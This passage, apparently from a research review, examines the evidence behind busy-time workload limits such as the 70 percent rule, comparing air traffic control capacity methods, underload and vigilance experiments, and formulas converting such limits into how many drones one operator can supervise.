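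Twelve of the fifteen participants reported a breakdown. Their scores poorly predicted who would report one. The participant with the smallest average tracking error reported a breakdown, while the one with the third-largest error did not.

The researchers then looked for a rule to detect these breakdowns automatically. Each rule defined a breakdown as a tracking error that stayed above a certain size for a certain time. For one participant, the best rule was an error of more than 10 pixels for 10 seconds, and for another it was more than 25 pixels for 25 seconds. No single rule worked well for everyone. The most sensitive rule detected an average of 99 percent of the time participants spent in breakdown, but also wrongly flagged 90 percent of the normal time. The strictest rule raised almost no false alarms but detected only 41 percent of the time spent in breakdown.

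Yoo's *Detection of operator performance breakdown in a multitask environment* found that limits set for each person don't last. In a second study, the same 12 people reported a breakdown, but the rules from the first study were no longer reliable. Pulse rate didn't help detect the change either. In a third study, the participants did only the joystick task, which became harder in much the same way as before, and nobody reported a breakdown. The breaking point therefore depended on the combination of tasks as well as the person.

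These results don't give a figure for utilization, because the joystick task never stops and participants were busy all the time at every level of difficulty. This also limits the seventy-percent rule, because a measure of busy time would not have reflected the difficulty that made these participants give up.

The straight line in the Pittsburgh results could also come from averaging operators whose performance drops suddenly at different levels of utilization. Suppose five operators each get 5 percent of decisions wrong up to a personal limit and 25 percent wrong above it, with limits at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent utilization.

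| Utilization | Operators above their limit | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 of 5 | 5% |
| 55% | 1 of 5 | 9% |
| 65% | 2 of 5 | 13% |
| 75% | 3 of 5 | 17% |
| 85% | 4 of 5 | 21% |
| 95% | 5 of 5 | 25% |

The average rises by the same amount at every step, even though no operator's performance declines steadily. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need enough data from each participant to fit a separate curve, but the published Pittsburgh analysis combines the participants' data.

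### Is one figure still useful?

Designers have to choose a workload limit before they know who will operate the system, and they can't build a different control station for each person. The psychologist Christopher Wickens described the need for such a limit in an abstract for a symposium that Gore (2011) introduced in *Workload as a Performance Shaping Factor for Human Performance Models*. Designers and mission planners want a "red line" above which workload is too high, and Wickens wanted models to define both where that line is and how much it varies.

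An average of 70 percent could serve as such a line even if nobody has a breakpoint exactly there. The five invented operators have an average limit of 70 percent, but at 70 percent utilization two of them are already past their own limits. A designer would have to choose 50 percent to protect all five, which would leave the most capable operator with a lot of unused time. Which limit is better depends on how serious the errors are and whether a colleague can take over from someone who is struggling.

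If performance declines steadily instead, there is no natural place for a limit, and setting one means trading more work against more mistakes. The Pittsburgh line illustrates this, although its error rates are far too high for a real system. With 20-second tasks, an operator at 70 percent utilization handles 42 tasks in 20 minutes and gets about 28 right and 14 wrong. At 80 percent, the operator handles 48 and gets about 31.5 right and 16.5 wrong, or about 3.4 more correct decisions and 2.6 more errors. The lower limit is better if an error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct decision does good, which would surely be true if the errors were collisions.

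The exact limit also matters less when performance declines gradually. On the Pittsburgh line, raising the limit from 70 to 75 percent would add less than one error per 100 decisions, so a designer would lose little by picking a round number. With a sharp breakpoint, the same change could matter a great deal.

Saephan and Sadler treat 40 to 70 percent as an acceptable range for their air taxi pilots, but they warn that the best range may be "highly application specific" and that earlier results may not hold for this kind of work. They call for experiments that compare utilization with the actual performance of people managing several aircraft.

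## Do other fields set the limit in the same place?

Air traffic authorities have to decide how many aircraft a controller may handle without waiting for better experiments, and several do so by limiting busy time. Their limits range from 40 to 90 percent, and Europe's is 70. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what each authority counts as work and the period over which it averages busy time, so the limits can't be compared by percentage alone.

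### Europe's 42 minutes in an hour

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, uses a simulation method called CAPAN to estimate how much traffic a sector can take. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when the controller's workload is 70 percent of working time, or 42 minutes in an hour. "Workload" here means predicted utilization.

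The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, describes how to estimate a sector's capacity by simulation in its draft *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026). The software simulates aircraft flying through the sector. Whenever an aircraft does something a controller must deal with, such as entering the sector or starting to descend, the software adds a task with a standard duration. The tasks cover flight data, searching for conflicts, coordination with other controllers, routine radio calls and radar work. Analysts normally run the traffic 25 times with varied entry times, then plot task time per hour against the number of aircraft entering. The sector's capacity is the number of aircraft at which the fitted curve crosses 70 percent of the hour.

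According to Russo, the other 30 percent covers work that the software can't tie to an event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen, and time to recuperate. A controller at the limit may therefore also be working for most of the remaining 18 minutes of the hour. This differs from a planning margin, which would keep the 30 percent free for surprises. A controller can stop monitoring to deal with an emergency, but then nobody is watching the rest of the traffic.

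Russo explains that EUROCONTROL arrived at 70 percent by fine-tuning the simulation's event logic during the first CAPAN studies, alongside several real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, add that an operational trial supported the threshold. So the figure has some basis in how controllers cope, but it also depends on the task times set in the model. If controllers find 40 aircraft an hour too many, and the software assigns 42 minutes of tasks to that traffic, the limit is 70 percent. If the analysts had made every task 10 percent longer, the same traffic would produce 46 minutes of tasks and a limit of 77 percent, although the controllers would be no more capable.

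The same threshold can also give different capacities depending on the method. Flynn and colleagues compared ways of calculating capacity for 14 sectors run from Maastricht in the Netherlands. For one sector, a calculation based on the busiest hour gave 36 aircraft an hour, while a fitted curve gave 49. The curve averages simple and complex traffic, whereas traffic in the busiest hour is usually the most complex.

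Twelve of the sectors had a declared capacity, which the local air traffic service reports so that flow managers can protect the sector from overload. These averaged 42 aircraft an hour, compared with 43 from the busiest-hour method and 47 from the curve. Flynn and colleagues treat an estimate as accurate if it is close to the declared capacity. But a declared capacity reflects what the service already considers acceptable, so a match doesn't show that controllers start to fail at that point.

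### Britain's limits on the average and the peak

A British model called DORATASK uses two limits together, which ICAO's *ATC Sector Capacity Assessment* quotes. Average workload at capacity must be below 80 percent, and workload may exceed 90 percent for no more than 2.5 percent of the time. In an hour, that means an average of less than 48 minutes of work and no more than 90 seconds above 90 percent workload.

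DORATASK counts more kinds of work as busy time than CAPAN does. It includes tasks an observer can see, such as radio calls and marking flight strips, as well as detecting conflicts, planning how to resolve them, and monitoring the progress of flights. It counts recovery time separately. A controller who is busy 80 percent of the time by this count could easily be at 70 percent by a count that leaves out monitoring.

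The limit on peaks can be stricter than the limit on the average. If workload readings follow a bell curve, 2.5 percent of them are more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. A sector with an average of 80 percent therefore passes only if the standard deviation is about 5 points or less. If it is 10 points, the average can be at most about 70 percent. This matches the European figure only because the example uses a standard deviation of 10 points.

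A peak limit also requires readings over periods much shorter than an hour, since each hour has only one hourly average. A drone designer could adopt this idea without using the same numbers.

The quoted criteria include no reason for choosing 80, 90 or 2.5, and they don't show which limits British controllers use today. They are better read as planning rules than as measurements of human limits.

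### America's 90 percent

According to ICAO's 2026 guidance, the FAA's workload model sets the threshold at 90 percent of a 15-minute period, or 810 of 900 seconds. The model calculates a new 15-minute total for every minute of the day. The radar controller's tasks include scanning, accepting aircraft, handing them over, changing their altitudes and keeping them apart.

At a 2025 workshop, participants asked why the FAA's figure of 90 percent was so much higher than the others. According to the written record of the questions, ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), Vern Payne, who explained the FAA's methods, replied that the figure came from statistical analysis of types of operation and the sophistication of the automation. American systems handle duties such as coordinating flight plans, which leaves controllers more time to separate aircraft.

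This is a good argument if the lower limits reserve time for those duties, but a weaker one if they reserve it for rest or surprises. Automation that shortens each handover lets a controller handle more aircraft within the same limit, but it doesn't obviously enable the controller to stay busy for a larger share of the time.

One participant also asked how EUROCONTROL had determined its 70 percent figure, and another asked whether its method counts thinking time. The record marks both questions as answered but contains no written reply.

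An older and simpler FAA method allows even less spare time on paper. It assumes that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in 15 minutes, which gives each aircraft 36 seconds of the controller's time. The sector's capacity is then:

capacity = average flight time through the sector in seconds ÷ 36

If flights take six minutes to cross the sector, the capacity is 10 aircraft. At 36 seconds each, they need 360 seconds of work during those six minutes, so the controller is busy 100 percent of the time. Planners are supposed to adjust the capacity for complexity, terrain and other factors. The 36 seconds may also include pauses. Payne said observers measured it with stopwatches, but the guidance calculates it by dividing 900 seconds by 25 aircraft, which would count any pauses as work.

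### Checking a model without checking its limit

The FAA was testing models of this kind in the 1970s. *Validation of Air Traffic Controller Workload Models* (Robertson, Grossberg and Richards, 1979) compared one such model with the judgements of controllers at the Chicago control centre. The model multiplied the number of routine tasks by standard times, such as 3 seconds to send a message about altitude and 10 seconds to type in a new route. It then added time for surveillance and for preventing conflicts.

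It left out brief acknowledgements such as "Roger" because they take little mental work. If a controller speaks or hears 300 of these in an hour, at one second each, counting them would add five minutes of busy time. That is about 8 percentage points, nearly the difference between a limit of 70 percent and one of 80.

Five controllers spent a week rating the pace of work in the sectors, and Robertson and colleagues concluded that the model could serve as an index of workload. An index only has to rise and fall with what it measures. If the researchers had doubled every task time, the correlation with the ratings would have been the same, but a sector at 35 percent would have moved to 70. A model can therefore pass this sort of test without supporting any particular percentage as the limit.

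### From task time to the number of controllers

*Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010), a report by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies, examined a later model, the Task Load Model. The MITRE Corporation had built it for the FAA to analyse how much traffic a sector could take. The FAA later also used it to estimate how many controllers each sector needed, usually one or two. Mary Cummings, whose drone experiments support the seventy-percent rule, was on the report's 13-member committee.

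The committee considered the model a marked improvement on earlier ones, which counted aircraft without allowing for how complicated their movements were. Its main criticism was that the FAA was using the model's task times to decide whether the lead controller needed an associate, even though the model covered only the lead controller's tasks.

Suppose the lead controller has 30 minutes of tasks in an hour and the associate has 15. One person doing both jobs would be busy for 45 minutes, or 75 percent of the time, but the model, which counts only the lead's tasks, would show 50 percent. Applying a threshold to that 50 percent means little unless someone knows how much work the model leaves out.

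MITRE tried several ways to fill the gap. In 2010 it was using fuzzy logic, which lets something belong partly to a category such as "heavy traffic". Experts gave complexity weights to the missing tasks, but nobody had identified those tasks or measured how long they took. The committee concluded that the method added little more than "spurious precision" and made the model harder to understand.

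Many of the lead controller's task times were also doubtful. MITRE had estimated them by adding up small mental and physical steps, largely on expert judgement, and had checked them only loosely against a few experiments done for other purposes. The committee saw no need to estimate the times this way, since researchers can watch and time controllers at work.

Validating the final staffing estimates was even harder, because there is no independent measure of how many controllers a sector needs. MITRE showed the estimates to groups of experts, many of whom managed or staffed the control centres. The committee warned that the experts' opinions and past staffing records could both be biased towards existing practice. Comparing CAPAN's results with declared capacities has the same weakness.

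The Transportation Research Board recommended measuring the tasks of both controllers and testing the model's main assumptions. Two of these assumptions, that people do one task at a time and that they keep the same pace as the load grows, matter for any limit on busy time. If people overlapped tasks or worked faster, the calculated load would be too high, as in Schmidt's model.

These criticisms don't refute the FAA's 90 percent threshold for sector capacity. The committee thought enough tasks were covered to analyse capacity, although its doubts about task times apply there too. ICAO's 2026 guidance recommends estimating those times from field observations and simulations with people, which is close to what the committee wanted. But it gives no error rates for controllers above and below 90 percent.

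### A limit on radio time

Brazil and Saudi Arabia use a formula with a typical limit of 60 percent where controllers have surveillance, such as radar, and 40 percent where they don't:

number of aircraft = φT ÷ (ητ)

T is the average time an aircraft spends in the sector, η is the number of radio exchanges per aircraft, and τ is the average length of an exchange. The guidance defines φ as the share of a controller's time available for planning the separation of aircraft. In its example, φ is 60 percent, flights take 12 minutes to cross the sector, and each needs six exchanges of nine seconds, which gives a result of eight aircraft.

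Those eight aircraft need 432 seconds of radio time in 720 seconds, or 60 percent. So although the definition refers to planning, the formula in effect caps radio time. Updating flight strips and coordinating with other controllers have to fit into the other 40 percent. If each aircraft needs another nine seconds of that work, the total becomes 504 seconds, or 70 percent.

The inputs are easy to check. The Saudi method calls for at least 25 observations of each quantity during peak traffic. Timing radio calls more carefully improves the estimate of how busy controllers are, but it can't show whether 60 percent is the right limit.

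### Aircrew and control rooms

Aircraft designers use a related method called timeline analysis. The analyst lists the crew's tasks in the order they occur, estimates how long each takes, and divides the mission into short segments. The result for each segment is:

time ratio = time required ÷ time available

Suppose a pilot has a 12-second radio call, a 24-second checklist, 7 seconds of work on the flaps and landing gear, and a 5-second course correction, all within one minute. The ratio of time required to time available is 48 ÷ 60, or 80 percent. Another 20-second call would raise it to 113 percent. Unlike logged busy time, this ratio can exceed 100 percent because it is calculated from planned work, before anyone tries to do it. The analyst can then move a task to a quieter segment, give it to another crew member or automate it.

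A crew won't necessarily fail at a ratio above 100 percent. In the time-pressure experiment described earlier, people could roughly keep up at 125 percent. A low ratio doesn't guarantee good performance either, because the ratio doesn't account for how hard each task is.

Engineers often quote 80 percent as the highest acceptable ratio. Without a primary source, that figure isn't evidence that pilots begin to make mistakes at 80 percent. The limit may simply leave sensible room for tasks that take longer than planned.

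No comparable percentage with a primary source is available for industrial control rooms. *Human factors*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that excessive workload can slow people down and cause slips, lapses and mistakes. It also notes that experienced staff may find the same task less demanding, and that workload can peak during incidents and plant shutdowns. A limit based on a normal shift could therefore fail just when operators most need spare time. The guidance doesn't support or contradict a 70 percent limit in process control, the other field from which the rule supposedly came.

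### Would the same controller pass every test?

ICAO's *Highlights of the Workshop* lists workload thresholds of 90 percent for the United States, 70 percent for Europe, and 60 percent for Brazil and Saudi Arabia. These percentages don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that the FAA is less cautious than Brazil.

| Method | What counts as work | Averaging window | Limit | Basis for the limit |
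|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL's CAPAN | Tasks triggered by events, including conflict search but not general monitoring | One hour | 70% | Tuning alongside real-time simulations, and an operational trial |
| Britain's DORATASK | Visible tasks, conflict detection, planning and monitoring | One hour in ICAO's example, with a separate limit on peaks | Average below 80%; above 90% for at most 2.5% of the time | Quoted as a principle, without a reason |
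| FAA workload model | Radar controller's tasks, including scanning | 15 minutes | 90% | Statistical analysis and level of automation, according to Payne |
| FAA simple method | 36 seconds per aircraft | Average time in the sector | 100% before adjustments | Stopwatch observations, or 25 aircraft in 15 minutes |
| Brazil and Saudi Arabia | Radio exchanges | Average time in the sector | 40% without surveillance, 60% with it | Typical values, without a reason |
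| Aircrew timeline analysis | All planned tasks | Short mission segments | 80%, often quoted | No primary source |

A controller who spends 42 minutes of an hour on event-driven tasks is busy 70 percent of the time by EUROCONTROL's count. If the controller also spends 12 of the other 18 minutes scanning the radar, the total is 54 minutes, or 90 percent, by a count that includes scanning. The two limits could therefore describe the same workload.

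The averaging window can have a similar effect. A controller who works 13.5 minutes in one quarter of an hour and 9.5 minutes in each of the other three also works 42 minutes in total, so the busiest quarter is at 90 percent and the hour is at 70 percent. These examples use invented scanning amounts and peaks, so they show only that the limits could agree.

The European figure comes closest to independently confirming the seventy-percent rule. It draws on simulations with working controllers and, like the logs in the drone experiments, leaves general monitoring out of busy time. But CAPAN counts mental work such as searching for conflicts, which a log of open windows could miss. It is also unclear, as with the missile experiment, whether the researchers already had Schmidt's figure in mind.

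A 70 percent limit can also arise with no human involved. Fujitsu's *Recommendations for CPU utilization* advises keeping a single computer processor below 70 percent for the main application when response time is critical, to limit queueing. It accepts higher loads for machines with several processors, and up to 100 percent for batch work where each job's finishing time doesn't matter. Since the processor limit comes from queueing, the matching number doesn't by itself show that people get flustered or lose track of the situation at that load.

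The American limit of 90 percent may be a closer comparison than the European limit of 70 percent for a drone control station that logs screen-watching as work, provided the designer also checks every 15 minutes.

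## Does performance also suffer when the operator has too little to do?

Air traffic authorities use only upper limits, but an operator can also have too little to do. The National Academies book on air traffic control recommended considering the range of controllers' workload from low to high. In experiments with long, quiet missions, most people's attention drifted from the screen, though some still performed very well. Researchers have proposed lower limits of 30 and 40 percent utilization, but the evidence for both is weak.

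### From mice to drone operators

The usual argument for a lower limit is the inverted-U curve named after Yerkes and Dodson. In their 1908 experiments, mice learned to choose between two boxes and got an electric shock when they chose the wrong one. According to *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, mice with a simple task did steadily better as arousal increased, but mice with harder tasks did best at a moderate level and worse at the highest. Other researchers later found similar results in cats, rats and people.

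Applying this curve to drone operators means treating shock strength as arousal and arousal as workload, and neither assumption is reliable. A mouse that gets a weak shock has little reason to learn, but an operator on a quiet shift may be highly motivated and have nothing to respond to. According to *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, the 1908 report concerned animals learning under compulsion and is "only tangentially related" to human performance under stress. The critique also rejects the idea that a single level of arousal explains the curve.

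The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen criticised textbook accounts of the law in a 1994 article. Teigen (2017) complained that as more authors cited the article, a smaller share cited it correctly.

Even if the curve applied to operators, it could not be used to set a percentage limit, because Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of a shock, which cannot be converted into busy time. The best shock level also depended on the difficulty of the task, so an operator who confirms routine course changes might need a different limit from one who chooses targets.

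### Losing vigilance

Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, is more relevant. Hart cites two studies of air traffic monitoring in which people became slower to notice conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. In other studies, people who reported more boredom also reacted more slowly, although tiredness could have caused both.

Errors by working controllers are harder to interpret. Hart reports that a high percentage of errors caused by poor planning or lapses of attention happened when traffic was simple. But if controllers spent 60 percent of their time in simple traffic, about 60 percent of these errors would happen then even if simple traffic didn't make them more likely.

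Most laboratory studies of vigilance present far more events than a quiet drone mission does. In one sonar experiment, listeners heard about ten target tones a minute. Such studies show how people perform when they watch or listen for a long time, which isn't the same as having little to do.

### Four hours with four and a half minutes of work

Hart therefore designed a mission in which very little happened. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their speed in the earlier moderate-workload study, so a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. The software made four targets available to find, one each hour. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They could use the internet, read, eat and talk.

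Required tasks took up an average of 1.87 percent of participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Including the work they set themselves, participants were busy for 11.4 percent of the time, or about 27 minutes. Busy time did not differ significantly between those prompted to review plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes (p = 0.935).

They were distracted from the mission for 44 percent of the time, focused on it for 34 percent and divided their attention for the other 22 percent. The time they spent focused fell during the mission and levelled off in the last two hours.

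Performance varied widely and did not peak at intermediate levels of busy time. Five participants destroyed neither of the two hostile targets, while more than a third destroyed both. Busier participants generally found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but this doesn't show that being busy helped them, because finding a target creates further tasks.

The vehicles also tracked their targets less of the time when operators were busier, with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of utilization. Hart thinks the operators' interventions interrupted the automation. Busier participants tended to answer questions from the command centre less accurately (a correlation of −0.498, p = 0.005), which counts against Hart's interpretation of this result as a sign of mental underload.

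### Why the experiment could not test the curve

Testing the low end of the curve requires groups that differ in how busy they are. The prompts raised required utilization from 1.58 percent in the least busy group to 2.41 percent in the busiest, a difference of two minutes over four hours. Participants' own extra work far exceeded this difference.

Every participant was also busy for only about 5 to 18 percent of the time. If performance drops sharply as utilization falls from 40 to 20 percent, all of them were already past the drop, so their results would not show it. The design therefore supports Hart's statement in the results chapter that the experiment "neither confirmed nor disconfirmed" the low end of the curve, but not the stronger claim in the conclusion that the curve "does not hold true" for low workload in this kind of supervision.

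The stronger statement relies on a comparison with the moderate-workload study, in which participants were busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. The quiet mission produced both the best and the worst scores. But participants in the earlier sessions had ten minutes to destroy five hostile targets out of ten, while those in the quiet mission had four hours to destroy two. Because the tasks differed in these ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of utilization.

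### Can a distracted operator still do well?

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent support. It emphasises that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best participant scored only 1 percent below the winner.

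According to Hart, this participant spent about two hours in a political debate with someone else in the room, but turned back to the mission about 42 times an hour. The other debater looked at a personal laptop during the pauses and was not among the top performers.

A rough calculation shows why frequent checks help. An operator who checks 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds, and looks away for 40 percent of each cycle is absent for about 34 seconds at a time. A request that arrives at a random moment then waits about 7 seconds on average for the operator to look back. If another operator is away for 44 percent of the time in five-minute stretches, and requests make no sound, the average wait is 66 seconds. The simple queueing formula predicts a wait of less than 3 seconds for someone who is 11.4 percent busy with 20-second tasks, because it assumes that an operator with no task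 in hand responds at once. The 66-second wait is longer even than the 47 seconds the formula predicts at 70 percent utilization.

Distraction may still hurt performance. Across all of Hart's participants, people who focused more on the mission tended to perform better, although the correlation was marginally significant (0.372, p = 0.056). Mastracchio and colleagues also report that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster as their attention declined, perhaps because of practice, but the wording could also mean that their reactions got worse.

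In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage regular checks with doorbell-like chimes that became more and less frequent in a cycle. Nine students each completed two four-hour missions on the same simulator, one with the chimes. The chimes produced no significant improvement, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching the screen.

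| | Hart | Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 9 |
| Required utilization | 1.87% | 2.1% |
| Total utilization | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Time focused on the mission | 34% | 64% |
| Time distracted | 44% | 12% |

The two groups had similar utilization, but one was distracted almost four times as much as the other. The nine students scored low on a boredom-proneness questionnaire, which may explain part of the difference. A designer could have predicted little of this difference from a log of busy time.

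### An alarm after hours of quiet

Neither drone experiment tested how operators respond to a sudden emergency. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu tested this with a simulated nuclear reactor. Thirty-six people with no experience of nuclear plants monitored it for up to four hours. An alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and they then had to follow a written procedure that the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes.

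Only 22 of the 36 participants cleared the alarm, although they had done little beforehand except watch, record readings and answer occasional questions. The success rate was 92 percent when the alarm came after 1.5 hours, 58 percent after 2.5 hours and 33 percent after 3.5 hours.

The groups with longer quiet periods also had less time to clear the alarm, so the quiet periods may not have caused the failures. Because the session always ended at four hours, the first group had two and a half hours to clear the alarm and the last group had 30 minutes. Those who succeeded took 51 minutes on average, so many of them would have failed with only half an hour. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to give everyone the same time after the alarm.

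The result for distractions doesn't have this problem. Half the participants could use the internet, books and phones. Of these, 44 percent cleared the alarm, compared with about 78 percent of the others (p = 0.046). But how much attention people paid before the alarm did not reliably predict how they handled it, so the distractions may have hurt performance afterwards, while people were working through the procedure. Thornburg and colleagues also suspect that short training and confusing instructions made the results more variable, and experienced reactor operators would probably do better.

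Distraction seems more dangerous in the reactor task than in the drone missions. The drones kept searching and tracking while their operator talked, so a quick look was often enough, but the reactor alarm required sustained work from someone who understood the situation.

### Where do the lower limits come from?

In their work on air taxis, Saephan and Sadler write that performance degrades when operators are busy less than 40 percent of the time. By this limit, a pilot with five air taxis has too little to do, being busy 35 percent of the time in their simulation. They cite the 2007 missile paper by Cummings and Guerlain for the limit. According to other accounts of the missile experiment, performance was worse with 16 missiles but did not suffer with 8, the lightest load. Hart cites the same paper when writing that steep drops in performance "have only been reported for high workload".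 The missile paper may contain a result that these accounts leave out, but the 40 percent limit needs better support before designers use it.

The 30 percent limit has a history similar to that of the 70 percent limit. Nneji (2019), in *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations*, writes that "some suggest" performance declines below 30 percent, as it does above 70. For this inverted-U pattern, Nneji cites Yerkes and Dodson, who did not measure busy time, and the 2013 boredom paper, among others. If that paper describes Hart's participants, none of them was busy enough to show what happens at 30 percent. Nneji also cites the 2010 chapter by Cummings and Nehme. Nehme's simulation had a boundary at 30 percent, but it seems to have been an assumption, like the one at 70. Cummings supervised both Nehme's and Nneji's theses, so Nneji's use of the figure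 does not independently confirm it.

People in the Coventry experiment were more aware of the situation with five vehicles than with three, which is better evidence that a light load can be a problem. But the experiment doesn't establish a lower limit for utilization, because the participants' work was almost all watching.

### What low utilization can hide

Low utilization shows only that tasks took up little time, so a designer can't assume from it that the operator is ready for an emergency. An operator at 15 percent utilization has time to respond, but may be looking at a phone when the emergency starts and may need to work out what the drones have been doing.

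Average utilization can also hide short periods of intense work. Hart quotes a pilot of the Predator, a military drone, who described 12-hour shifts as 90 percent boredom and 10 percent action. If the pilot were fully busy during the action and idle otherwise, utilization would be 100 percent for a total of 72 minutes but 10 percent over the whole shift. Saephan and Sadler found a milder version of this pattern. Among the example runs they plotted, those with the lowest utilization for a given number of aircraft tended to have long queues, because calls came in clusters with quiet periods between them.

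Adding work until the operator is busy 30 or 40 percent of the time is a doubtful remedy. Hart's participants made extra work for themselves but were still distracted for almost half the mission, and some of that work disrupted target tracking. A more direct test would be to introduce a rare, unannounced problem late in a realistic shift and measure how long the operator takes to notice and correctly handle it.

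## How is a busy-time limit turned into a number of drones?

A designer can turn a busy-time limit into a fleet size by working out how much of the operator's time each drone takes. The fleet size usually depends more on how long a drone can fly unattended than on whether the limit is 60, 70 or 80 percent. Some engineers also apply the limit in real time, using software that holds work back when the operator has been too busy.

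### One drone's share of the operator

Interaction time (IT) is the time an operator spends on a drone each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can then leave it alone. Each cycle lasts NT + IT, so one drone takes up this share of the operator's time:

share = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

An operator who is busy all the time can handle as many drones as there are such shares in 100 percent. This number is the fan-out:

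fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) credit the formula to Olsen and Wood, who proposed it in 2003 for robots of a single type.

Let u_max be the limit on busy time, and let b be the share of time the operator spends on work that doesn't depend on the number of drones. The number of drones is then:

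N = (u_max − b)(NT + IT) ÷ IT, rounded down

Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for 160 seconds. Each drone takes 20 of every 180 seconds, or 11.1 percent of the operator's time.

| Assumption | N before rounding | Drones | Operator's busy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare time | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Limit of 70% | 6.3 | 6 | 67% |
| Limit of 70%, with 20% for radio and reporting | 4.5 | 4 | 64% |

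In the last case, a fifth drone would raise busy time to 76 percent.

If the limit comes from a log that left out screen-watching, b should leave it out too.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case with four drones.

| Change | N before rounding | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4 |
| Limit of 60% | 3.6 | 3 |
| Limit of 80% | 5.4 | 5 |
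| Limit of 90% | 6.3 | 6 |
| Interaction time of 10 seconds | 8.5 | 8 |
| Interaction time of 40 seconds | 2.5 | 2 |
| Neglect time of 80 seconds | 2.5 | 2 |
| Neglect time of 320 seconds | 8.5 | 8 |

For the same percentage change, the limit has the largest effect on N. Raising the limit by a tenth, from 70 to 77 percent, increases N by 14 percent, while raising neglect time by a tenth increases it by only 9 percent. But designers are likely to make much larger errors in estimating the two times. In the online test that Nehme used, tasks took from about 3 to 25 seconds. By comparison, choosing a limit of 65 percent instead of 70 changes N by less than half a drone.

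Neglect time also depends on the designer's standards, because it ends when the drone's performance drops below an acceptable level. A designer who accepts a larger navigation error gets a longer neglect time, and therefore a larger fleet, with the same type of drone.

Operators can also shorten neglect time by returning to a vehicle before it needs attention. Nehme and Cummings simulated operators who returned to each vehicle after three-quarters or half of its neglect time. When the simulated operators intervened more often, they were busier and performance usually fell. In the drone example, an operator who checks each aircraft after 80 seconds has time for only two, even if the automation could manage alone for 160.

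### Mixed fleets

If the drones differ, the designer should add up their shares of the operator's time. Averaging the neglect times first can give the wrong answer, as Nehme and Cummings's simulation of four teams shows. Each team had three vehicles, with an average interaction time of 10 seconds.

| Average neglect times | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|
| 60, 60 and 60 seconds | 43% |
| 30, 60 and 60 seconds | 54% |
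| 60, 60 and 120 seconds | 36% |
| 30, 60 and 120 seconds | 47% |

The last team's neglect times average 70 seconds. Using that average in the formula gives a busy time of 37.5 percent, almost ten percentage points too low, because the vehicle that needs attention every 40 seconds adds more work than the undemanding one saves.

In the simulation, the mixed team kept the operator busier than the team of identical vehicles and performed worse. Nehme and Cummings attribute this to time lost switching between different kinds of vehicle. Switching probably contributed, but the calculations show the mixed team would have required more work even without it.

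The time it takes to switch between drones can reduce the number an operator can supervise. If the operator in the drone example needs 5 seconds to recall what each aircraft was doing, interaction time rises to 25 seconds and the maximum fleet size falls from four drones to three.

Simulated performance fell steeply as utilization rose, with a correlation of −0.90. The model assumes the same U-shaped penalty as in Nehme's thesis, so this result isn't evidence for a busy-time limit.

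### Shared tasks and simultaneous requests

The formula also treats each drone's work as separate, but some tasks involve the whole fleet, such as reviewing a plan that covers every aircraft. The designer can include these tasks in b, since they take about as long for four drones as for eight.

Some tasks grow faster than the number of drones. Suppose the drones share a small area and, for each pair, the operator spends 5 seconds of every 180 checking that the two will stay apart. Four drones make 6 pairs, which adds 17 percentage points to the operator's busy time. Six drones make 15 pairs, which adds 42 points and raises the total from the 67 percent given by the simple formula to 108 percent.

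If a storm or a lost satellite signal makes six drones need 20 seconds of help each at the same time, the last one waits 100 seconds for its turn. If all six must have new instructions within a minute, the operator can help only three in time, regardless of the operator's average busy time.

Better automation can make this problem worse. Doubling neglect time to 320 seconds raises the limit from 6 drones to 11 when the operator has no other work. If all 11 need the operator at once, the last one waits 200 seconds. A designer should also divide the time available in an emergency by the interaction time, and use the result if it is smaller than the busy-time limit on the number of drones. The alternative is to give the drones a safe way to wait.

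### Counting the time drones spend waiting

Even in normal flying, the conversion assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured how far this was from the truth in their simulation of four drones attacking air defences. They added wait time (WT) to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT includes two of the three kinds of waiting described earlier, queueing and late noticing. The third, the time the operator spends working out a solution, is part of IT.

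Twelve people took part, three using each of four versions of the scheduling software. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. The third added recommendations for relieving busy periods, and the fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

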